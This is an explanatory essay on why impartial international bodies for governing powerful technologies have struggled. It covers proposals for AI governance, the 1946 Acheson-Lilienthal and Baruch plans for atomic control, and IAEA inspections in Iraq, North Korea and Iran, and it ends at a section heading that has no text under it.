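# Why Impartial Bodies for Governing Powerful Technologies Have Struggled, and What That Implies for AI

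## What an impartial body is and what it can be asked to do

An impartial body is an organisation that finds facts, makes rules or gives judgments without favouring any of the parties its work affects. Weapons inspectorates, scientific panels, several United Nations (UN) agencies and some companies' oversight boards all claim to be impartial. Governments have used international organisations to manage new technologies since at least 1865, when they founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris because the telegraph required agreements across borders. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that every major technology since then, from civil aviation to the internet, has prompted calls for new international laws and organisations. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now prompting the same calls.

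### Who decides about AI at present

Governments and companies disagree about what risks AI poses, which safeguards it needs and who should set them, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The companies also disagree with one another about whether to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind back the idea but have not helped work out the details. The heads of Meta and of the chipmaker Nvidia want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

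Each party has some reason to doubt the others as judges. Companies would be ruling on their own products. Governments compete for the advantages of AI, and Ho, Barnhart and colleagues warned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that this competition may leave states unwilling to regulate AI adequately. Small states worry about both companies and other governments. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in November 2026 that such states often have no say in the rules that affect them. She wants any government that buys access to an AI model to be able to cut it off in an emergency (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026). An impartial body offers a way around this distrust because the parties need to trust only the body, not each other.

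As of December 2026, no international organisation has the authority to bind governments and companies worldwide on how they develop or use AI. On 23 November António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on member states to "begin discussions" on a common framework for managing AI risks. He wants the framework within a year and with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

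Existing international AI bodies are mostly for study and discussion. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a forum open to all countries, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, when its co-chairs are to seek "common understandings" on priority areas. China has proposed, and will host, a separate World AI Cooperation Organization. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia and Brazil among the countries that signed in July. By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had just become the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The organisation's declared priorities are cooperation and help for developing countries.

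The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It enters into force only after five states, including at least three Council members, have ratified it, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, whose latest entry dates from June 2026, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, but only one ratification, by the European Union (EU). The EU also has a binding AI Act, which is an exception to the general picture, but only a regional one, since it covers AI systems that companies sell or use in the EU.

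The gap exists despite wide interest in AI among governments. In the UN's general debate of September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, up from five in 2022, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). Agreement is less common. In November a UN committee voted on a fairly modest draft resolution, introduced by Russia, that would affirm the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development. It passed by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Much of the dispute was over who sets the agenda and where. The EU complained that the text tried to influence another UN process before talks there had properly begun, and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.

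### Impartial, independent and neutral

The words "impartial", "independent" and "neutral" have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. An impartial body favours no party and applies the same test to each. An independent body takes no orders from governments, owners or funders. A neutral body takes no side in a conflict.

A body can easily have one of these properties without the others. Greenpeace is independent of governments and companies because it accepts no money from them, but it campaigns openly for one side of an argument, so nobody would ask it to arbitrate. The commission that supervised the Korean armistice of 1953 was neutral in the narrow, technical sense that its four member countries (Sweden, Switzerland, Poland and Czechoslovakia) had sent no combat troops to the war. But each side had nominated two of the four, and the commission's officers answered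 to their own governments.

The distinction between impartiality and neutrality causes the most trouble in practice. If inspectors find that a government used poison gas in a war, the finding is very damaging to that side, and the government will probably call them biased. But the inspectors have been impartial if they would have reached the same finding about any other government on the same evidence. Some bodies avoid the problem by not giving verdicts at all. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, describes its work as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". The literature review *International AI Institutions* quotes this motto as typical of scientific bodies.

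Formal independence is the protection a body's rules give it, such as fixed terms of office or its own budget. De facto autonomy is its freedom in practice to act against the wishes of powerful members or owners. A board can have a lot of formal independence but little de facto autonomy if, for example, the people on it have fixed terms but expect the company that pays them to close the board after an unwelcome ruling.

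What an impartial body can do also depends on what the parties believe about its members. The UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its AI panel in February 2026, before they had assessed anything. Only the United States and Paraguay voted no, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Ukraine abstained because it objected to the presence of a Russian expert on AI regulation.

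### Five tasks, from weakest to strongest

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international institutions could perform for AI, and *International AI Institutions* sorts past and proposed bodies into seven models. Some of this work, such as joint research or sharing the benefits of AI, needs little impartiality. The work that does need it falls into five tasks, listed here from those that give the body the least power to those that give it the most.

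The mildest task for an impartial body is assessing evidence. The body gathers what researchers know, says how sure they are, and leaves the response to others. Its findings can still make a fact hard to deny. Its weakness is that it depends on the evidence available to it. Critics cited in *International AI Institutions* expect an AI panel to have a harder time than the climate panel did, because companies restrict access to much of the relevant data and scientists agree less about some of the risks.

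A body that writes rules, whether voluntary standards or binding obligations, becomes involved in politics, and much depends on how its members vote. Wide membership gives the rules legitimacy but also pulls them towards whatever the most reluctant member will accept. The Center on International Cooperation sees this tension in the UN's Global Dialogue. Ho and colleagues also doubt that an international standard-setter could keep up with AI's development.

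Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or other evidence, whether a party does what it promised. It requires much more of the parties than rule-writing does, because they must open sites, records or computer systems to outsiders. In 2023 Ho and colleagues found little international oversight or certification of AI. They expected adequate monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, though they thought rival powers might share an interest in the safety of advanced systems.

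Judging violations is a separate task from inspection, though the two are easily confused. An inspector can report how much uranium a plant has enriched, but someone must still decide whether that breaks the agreement. Röhrlich observes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreement over where the line between peaceful and dangerous use lay. Judging may include attribution, an official finding of who was responsible for a violation. It need not include enforcement, which means imposing consequences on the guilty party, such as loss of rights, trade measures or sanctions. States often leave enforcement to a different organisation or to themselves.

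The strongest task is owning or licensing the technology, which means that the body holds the dangerous material itself or that nobody may use it without the body's permission. Ho and colleagues give two nuclear examples, an existing fuel bank and an Atomic Development Authority that governments discussed after the Second World War but never built. Licensing fits better with ownership than with monitoring compliance, where they place it, because refusing a licence stops an activity before it starts, while an inspector usually arrives afterwards. For AI, the obvious thing to control would be compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. At present, national governments control compute for their own purposes. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands, for example, restrict sales to China of some AI chips or of the machines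 that make them.

A body's mandate, the written list of what it may do and on which subjects, can combine several of these tasks. The framework that Guterres proposed in November would combine rule-writing with a form of inspection, since it would include common approaches to testing, safety standards, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. His list includes neither penalties nor licences, which is probably realistic, because states give up more with each step from assessment to ownership. In the nuclear case, Röhrlich writes, states adopted the instruments they "were willing to agree on" rather than the most foolproof ones.

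### Six ways to fail

Bodies with any of these tasks can fail in six ways:

- Non-creation: states or owners discuss the body but never set it up, or they sign an agreement that never enters into force.
- Blocked decisions: the body exists, but its members cannot muster the agreement its rules demand.
- Denied access: the parties under scrutiny refuse to hand over records and data or to let inspectors in.
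- Capture: those whom the body should judge or regulate come to control it or strongly influence it.
- Starvation: members withhold money, leave, or never join in the first place.
- Neglect: the body does its work and reports, and nobody with power acts on the report.

Decisions are especially likely to be blocked under a consensus rule, where any member can veto a decision by objecting. Under such a rule, any one of the 57 objections in the November vote on AI would have defeated it. AI governance also shows early signs of other failures. The Council of Europe's convention could still end as a case of non-creation. Zambia abstained in the November vote because poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue, and starvation tends to begin with this kind of funding gap.

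One hostile government can cause several of these failures at once by turning inspectors away, vetoing the response and withholding its dues. Capture is the hardest to detect because a captured body keeps meeting and publishing much as before. Some apparent failures are not the body's fault, since it should be judged against the mandate it received. A scientific panel with no power to limit an activity, for example, is not responsible for the absence of limits.

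### The choice of cases

The following sections cover the 1946 plan for atomic energy, the nuclear inspectors who came later, the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, the talks on autonomous weapons, the scientific panels on climate and AI, and the boards that technology companies set up to oversee themselves. In each case, the stakes were high, rival powers or owners wanted different outcomes, and the body claimed, or would have had to claim, impartiality. The company boards fit this description least well, because the conflict there is mainly between a firm's commercial interests and everyone else's, and neither side is backed by an army.

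A selection like this over-represents famous failures, because journalists and historians write about the inspector whom a government turns away, not the one who finds everything in order. Debate about AI also tends to return to familiar examples. *International AI Institutions* counts 35 that writers commonly invoke and another 24 that look promising but rarely come up. To partly correct for this bias, the selection includes two successes, the protection of the ozone layer and the regulation of civil aviation. Because they were chosen for having worked, comparing them with the failures can suggest what made the difference but cannot show how often such bodies fail. Estimating that requires the statistical studies discussed later.

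A weak inspectorate may still be better than the alternatives, or worse, and we can't tell which from its record alone. Creating a new organisation is only one approach to governing AI across borders. *International AI Institutions* describes others, such as passing national laws with effects abroad, applying existing international law, and giving existing organisations new duties. It notes that states have lately leaned towards extending what they already have.

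The nuclear comparison needs particular care because it dominates the debate and has inspired calls for an AI agency on the same model. In the mid-1950s states held most of the dangerous nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead AI development. Röhrlich accepts that difference but still thinks the history offers useful lessons, though not a blueprint. The founders of the nuclear order were about as unsure of their technology's future as policymakers are now about AI, and it took them more than ten years after the Second World War to build the first international nuclear authority.

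## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under an international authority

The first attempt to build such an authority began less than six months after Hiroshima. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission, with 12 member countries, to propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. To prepare a US plan for the commission, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee passed the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency; the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer; and three industrial executives. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which they produced in about seven weeks, set out the most detailed scheme of the period. It became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

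### Why inspection alone would fail

The consultants unanimously rejected the obvious plan they had started from, in which countries would promise not to build atomic bombs and inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Their first reason was technical. The process of producing material for power stations is, for much of the way, the same as for bombs, so an inspector in a lawful plant would have to work out what its owner meant to do with the product.

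Inspection would also be an enormous job. The consultants cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of where scientists worked. They doubted that talented people would take a job of auditing and looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would soon fall behind, and would struggle to search for types of factory they didn't know about.

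The consultants gave most weight to national rivalry. If each country could run its own plants, each would fear that its neighbours were cheating, and that fear would be a reason to start a secret programme. Inspectors questioning a country's citizens would also be publicly challenging its honesty every day. The consultants still wanted inspection, but wanted to reduce it to a manageable scale first.

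### What the Atomic Development Authority would own

They found a way to do this by controlling uranium. It is the only natural substance that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controlled it would also control every later step that depended on it. Geologists expected to find rich deposits only under special conditions.

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would have a monopoly on every dangerous activity. They counted an activity as dangerous if it helped solve one of the three main problems of making a bomb: getting the raw material, turning it into plutonium or enriched uranium, and building the weapon. The Authority would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium (a metal that can yield bomb material once some uranium is available). It would run the mines, refineries, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and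 it alone would do research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could keep the safer work, such as using medical tracers and running small research reactors. Later they could also run power reactors under licence, with fuel leased from the Authority.

Ownership would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove a hidden purpose, as they would if countries could mine it for peaceful purposes. The consultants wanted "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" that came early enough for other countries to respond. If the Authority suspected a site it had no right to enter, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which might then ask the government to open the site.

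A country could still seize the Authority's plants on its own soil. In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, so changing their legal owner would not have reassured other countries. The consultants proposed to spread plants and stockpiles among countries in a rough strategic balance. UN guards could be only a token force, so protection would have to come from the impossibility of hiding a seizure and from similar plants in the other powers' territory, which would keep them from starting far behind. Bernard Baruch, who later presented the American plan, estimated that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. The scheme thus offered about a year's warning of a new arms race but could not guarantee that one would be prevented.

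The plan made a weak technical assumption that the leased fuel could be "denatured" by mixing in another form of the same element to make it useless for bombs. The consultants who hoped to do this admitted that a country could reverse it with enough effort. Critics attacked the idea at once, and by 9 April, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a group of leading bomb scientists had met to review how much safety it offered. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history written for people thinking about AI, calls denaturing a speculative fix that later experience has not supported.

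The consultants also left open when the United States would give up its bombs. Acheson's committee noted that the plan required this only "at some stage". The consultants thought the order of steps should be negotiated, since it might decide whether other countries accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked. It was reasonable for a technical group to leave this to the diplomats, though it was the hardest part.

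### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko asked for

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to negotiate for the United States. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch kept the Authority and most of its functions, though he was vaguer about who would run the mines and promised little interference with private industry. He also made two changes that mattered in the talks.

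The first concerned punishment. The consultants had said nothing about enforcement, to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the US Energy Department's history in OSTI's *international control*. Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb illegally or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto such a penalty, so Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters. Several Americans thought fighting over the veto was pointless. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to act, and to go to war if necessary, whatever the voting rules were.

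Baruch also settled the timing that the consultants had left open, with a firm rule that American disarmament would come last. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system, including penalties, was working. Meanwhile, the Authority would survey the world's uranium, including the Soviet Union's. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this early survey as a hidden American veto, because the United States could collect the information and then abandon the plan. They list the survey among Baruch's changes, although the consultants had also put raw materials first.

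Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June by proposing the opposite order. Countries would sign a convention banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violators under its own laws. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, two committees under the Security Council would handle the exchange of scientific information and compliance, and the veto would remain.

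### From the vote of December 1946 to the end of the Commission

Neither side moved far. In August, according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Energy Control* (1946), Gromyko complained that no country had the right to tell others, in effect, to accept its plan or get no treaty. At the same meeting, the French delegate said the Commission had so far found only obstacles.

Papers from Stalin's files show that the Soviet position shifted somewhat in the autumn. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, warned in October that his country seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent control and special inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had meanwhile condemned the Baruch Plan as a device for preserving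 the American monopoly.

Baruch pressed for a decision before the year ended. On 30 December the Commission approved a report containing the main American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Council sent the question back to the Commission in March 1947. In June the Soviet government proposed a ban on atomic weapons and a separate convention to set up a control commission, according to a US government chronology in the archive of the human rights group ICAAD.

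In its third report, in May 1948, the Commission admitted that it had reached a stalemate. The General Assembly pressed it to continue, but the talks stopped in November 1949, according to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August. In January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the Commission and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission. The world had more than 100 atomic bombs by 1949 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons, including hydrogen bombs, by 1959.

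### Whether the Authority would have been impartial

As designed, the Authority had several features that an impartial body should have. It would have recruited staff from many countries and spread its property among them. Its central rule also required little judgment to apply. Because an unauthorised uranium mine either exists or does not, an official who disliked the Soviet government would have had trouble falsely claiming to have found one.

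But the plan left much else to the Authority's discretion, including where to build plants, which mines to work, how much to pay for them and who received the electricity from its reactors. The consultants saw these as hard questions and offered few answers. For a government that planned its whole economy, letting foreigners make such decisions inside its borders was a large concession, even if the foreigners were fair.

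The Soviet Union had reason to expect that the Authority would not be impartial. The United States and its allies dominated the UN in 1946, and the ten-to-none vote in December shows how the Commission divided. Skobel'tsyn thought that any controlling organisation would be "in reality, probably… American". A Russian account, Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), likewise objects that the plan provided for majority decisions when the majority clearly belonged to the United States. Even an honest staff would not have removed this worry, because a dependable majority could have chosen the Authority's leaders and decided which cases led to punishment.

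The Soviet alternative was no more impartial than the American plan, which gave the decision to a bloc the Soviet Union distrusted. With a veto, any of the five great powers could have blocked a finding against itself, and under Gromyko's draft each country's own courts would have punished its violators. The consultants had suggested a third possibility, going to an international court, but only for disputes over access, and neither government built on the idea.

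### Why neither side would go first

Even with a fair Authority, one side had to take the first irreversible step. A simple game shows why this was difficult. Suppose the agreement requires the Soviet Union to open its territory to the Authority and the United States to give up its bombs. The numbers below are invented, and higher is better.

| Outcome | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
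| No agreement, and an arms race follows | 1 | 1 |
| Both parts of the agreement carried out | 3 | 3 |
| Soviet Union opens up, United States keeps its bombs | 0 | 4 |
| United States gives up its bombs, Soviet Union stays closed | 4 | 0 |

Both countries prefer the completed agreement, which gives each a payoff of 3, to an arms race, which gives each 1. The Soviet Union moves first under Baruch's order. Once it has opened up, the United States gets 3 by giving up its bombs and 4 by keeping them, so it keeps them. The Soviet government can foresee this and refuses at the start, because it would get 0 by opening up and gets 1 from an arms race. Gromyko's order reverses the roles and also leads to an arms race, because the United States expects the Soviet Union to keep its border closed once the United States has disarmed.

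A deal is still possible if the first country trusts the second enough, but the worse betrayal would be, the more trust it needs. Call *p* the probability that the second country keeps its word. Going first is then worth 3*p* points on average, which is better than an arms race if *p* is above one third. If the first country would lose 10 points when betrayed, instead of getting 0, going first is worth 3*p* − 10(1 − *p*), and *p* has to be above about 85%.

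Soviet leaders had reason to make something like the second calculation. A survey of their mines and plants would also have given the United States a list of targets. American war planners badly lacked such a list in the late 1940s, and some American generals favoured attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb. Wallace wrote in 1946 that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the plan asked it to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. American officials had a similar fear, because they had sent most of their troops home and were counting on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

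One standard remedy is a penalty for stopping halfway. In the game, any penalty above 1 would make the second country prefer to finish. Baruch talked a great deal about penalties, but his list of offences did not include failing to move on to the next stage, and it is hard to see who could have punished the only country with atomic bombs. The other standard remedy is to split the exchange into many small steps, so that neither side risks much at each step. The American plan did this to a small extent, since the United States would have begun by sharing some secret theory, which Acheson's committee thought might shorten a determined rival's work by as much as a year. But a survey of uranium mines is difficult to divide up, and nobody can take back what it reveals.

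The game also assumes that both governments preferred the agreement to an arms race. If Stalin valued a Soviet bomb more than any agreement, no American guarantee would have persuaded him to open the country. American officials may also have been content with no deal if they expected to keep their monopoly for decades.

### Four explanations of the failure

The simplest explanation for the plan's failure is that Stalin was determined to have the bomb. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. The Wilson Center warns that the Soviet concessions that autumn may not mean Stalin wanted an agreement, since offering a reasonable-looking alternative also helped deny the United States any political gain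 from its monopoly. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) adds that Stalin would accept no plan that limited Soviet sovereignty. This explanation is fairly persuasive, although Gromyko's remark is a late recollection and describes a standoff in which each side expected the other to refuse.

Others put more of the blame on Washington. One historian whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite believes that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda, to make the Soviet Union refuse. There is better evidence of indifference than of a deliberate trap. Baruch and his advisers thought their terms were the best the United States could safely offer, and they preferred no agreement to a weaker one. By the middle of 1946, Zaidi and Dafoe write, the administration had lost whatever hope it had and kept talking mainly for propaganda. The consultants, however, seem to have believed in their scheme.

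Secrecy helps to explain the indifference. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would take about twenty years to build a bomb. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had predicted in 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They were right, but secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point openly, and Groves's access to secret information made him hard to contradict. Few officials knew how small the American arsenal was. One military plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs, but the country had only about seven at the end of that year. American officials were therefore overestimating what they would get without an agreement.

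A fourth explanation is that American officials mishandled the plan. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the consultants' report, brought in friends who knew little about atomic energy, and stressed the veto so much in public that he could hardly back down. Wu criticizes American officials for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. These mistakes made the offer worse, but they can't explain why Stalin would have turned down a better one.

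### Whether any version could have passed

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had more causes than it needed, and that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved the plan. They stress that, whatever the order of the plan's stages, any monitoring open enough to reassure the United States would have looked like a threat to the survival of the Soviet state. They can imagine success only in a very different world, such as one where Stalin died in 1945, the two powers were equally strong, or leaders worried far more about a distant arms race.

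Their study relies mainly on other historians' books and much less on archives, and they say the Soviet side is thinly covered. It also examines only one case. Still, the documents from Stalin's files give no reason to think he was close to accepting international ownership.

The alternatives that governments considered at the time support the same view. In December 1945 the State Department drew up a plan under which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. When the secretary of state presented the American proposal in Moscow that month without key passages on stages, Truman was upset and the passages had to be restored. Keeping the veto would have removed one Soviet objection with little disadvantage to the United States, if Wallace was right, but foreigners would still have been running mines and reactors on Soviet soil. Early American disarmament might have tempted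 Stalin, but Washington would not accept it. The agency that governments finally created in 1957 was much weaker and relied on inspecting national programmes, the approach the consultants had rejected.

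## Nuclear inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

That agency is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are usually thinking of its inspectors, but it also helps countries use nuclear energy. The agency now carries out most of its inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other countries in the treaty promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to place their nuclear material under safeguards, the agency's system of accounting, monitoring and inspections. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, so the agency can inspect only the plants they have agreed to open.

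### From an inspector's finding to the Security Council

Safeguards resemble a financial audit. A government declares what nuclear material it has and where, and reports later changes. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, and leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits. They then check whether the books balance:

*material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

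Even a plant that has diverted nothing can seldom account for exactly all of its material, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the pipes. If a plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, measurement error alone could put its accounts out by 10 kg. The agency treats 8 kg as enough for a bomb, so large plants need cameras and seals as well as scales. The bigger limitation is that accounting can show whether anything is missing from the declared stock, but reveals little about material the government never declared.

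Inspectors report to the agency's director general, now the Argentine diplomat Rafael Grossi, and do not judge countries themselves. The director general reports to a Board of Governors of 35 member states. The outgoing board picks 13 of them, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the conference of all members elects the other 22. The board decides most questions by majority vote, so no country has a veto there.

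If the board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it must, under the agency's statute, call for a remedy and report the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The board's own penalties are mild. It can cut off technical help or suspend a country's privileges as a member. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all countries, and its five veto-holding members are the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

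### Iraq: a missed programme and a correct finding

Iraq joined the NPT at the start, and for years inspectors found its declared uranium in order. After a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, the Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. It put the IAEA in charge of nuclear disarmament and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles. Within months inspectors discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods. One used huge electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned as inefficient after the Second World War. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors visited regularly, but they had seen only the parts that held declared material.

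The inspectors of 1991 succeeded partly because they had unusual powers. The UN Security Council had ordered Iraq to let them go anywhere, and sanctions would stay in place until Iraq complied. Even so, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when a team photographed trucks carrying the magnets, and in September officials held another team in a car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents.

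No ordinary member would accept such terms, but the discovery did lead to wider powers. In 1997 the board approved a model Additional Protocol to the standard safeguards agreement. A state that adopts it reports on its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to factories making enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material, often at a day's notice, and take samples. Particles wiped from a wall can show what a building once contained. The protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force.

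UNSCOM had a different weakness. It had no spies or aircraft of its own, so it borrowed staff, intelligence and a spy plane from governments, mainly the United States. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence agencies had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, partly without its knowledge. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first head, later said that the United States had also tried to use inspections to learn where Saddam Hussein was.

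Iraq had called the inspectors spies for years, often while hiding real weapons work, and the charge was now partly true. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and Iraq kept them out for almost four years. The Council replaced UNSCOM with a commission whose staff were employed by the UN instead of on loan from governments.

Inspectors returned in November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in three months of work. His staff had found that documents describing an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were fake. They also thought some aluminium tubes, which American officials had presented as parts for enrichment machines, were probably for rockets. Vice President Dick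 Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong, and the invasion began within two weeks of ElBaradei's report. An American-led search team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

This was a case of neglect, though the inspectors' record on other weapons was less clear. Hans Blix, who led the new commission, reported that Iraq had still not accounted for all its old chemical and biological weapons. He wanted months more to check, and did not say that Iraq had no such weapons.

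### North Korea: detection without a remedy

In North Korea the agency caught a false declaration almost at once. The country had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990.

The inspectors could test this by measuring how long ago the plutonium had been separated from spent fuel. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into another element, americium, with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium already present, so the amount in a sample shows how much time has passed since then. For every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241, there are about 5 atoms of americium after one year, 10 after two and 16 after three. Samples from the North Korean plant had several ages, which pointed to operations in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium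 also did not match the waste that had supposedly come from the same operation.

American satellite photographs showed two sites that looked like hidden nuclear waste stores. The agency asked to inspect them in February 1993, and North Korea refused. In March, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April the agency's board found the country in violation and reported it to the Security Council, which only called on it to reconsider its withdrawal. China, a permanent member, opposed sanctions.

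The United States then negotiated directly with North Korea. Under a 1994 deal, North Korea froze its plutonium plants, with IAEA inspectors watching, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed sanctions only after this test. North Korea has carried out five more tests since.

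The planners of 1946 wanted danger signals early enough for other countries to respond. In North Korea, the signal came 13 years before the first nuclear test, and the response was still inadequate. Other countries faced two problems that more inspectors would not have solved. War was an unattractive option because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. The NPT also lets a country leave on three months' notice if it claims that its supreme interests are in danger, and does not require it to give up what it built as a member.

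### Iran before the strikes

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building Natanz in secret was not in itself a clear violation, because the rules at the time required Iran to declare a plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. But inspectors then found that Iran had hidden other nuclear work, including enrichment experiments, for about 18 years. In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule that required it to report a new plant as soon as it decided to build one, but it later stopped applying the rule.

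The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain activities and then imposed sanctions, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts. In 2015 Iran reached a deal with the Council's five permanent members and Germany. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed to cap its stock of enriched uranium, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% (a level suited to power stations), and to accept very close inspection.

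The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's main limits. President Trump nevertheless withdrew the United States in May 2018, objecting that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran began exceeding the limits about a year later, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%. Bombs usually need about 90%, but enriching natural uranium to 60% takes well over nine-tenths of the work needed to reach 90%.

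A separate dispute concerned older activities. According to USIP's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, the agency had been investigating uranium traces at undeclared sites since 2018, and in June 2024 the board censured Iran for not cooperating. A year later Grossi concluded that three sites had been part of a secret, organised programme that lasted until the early 2000s. He also reported that Iran had cleaned up locations and had given answers that were not technically credible.

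On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in violation of its safeguards agreement by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards* (2025). DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against and that two members did not vote. In the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the board faulted Iran for failing to cooperate since 2019 over the undeclared material and sites. It expressed concern about Iran's growing stock of highly enriched uranium but did not accuse Iran of building a bomb. It also put off its formal report to the Security Council.

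### The strikes and the loss of access

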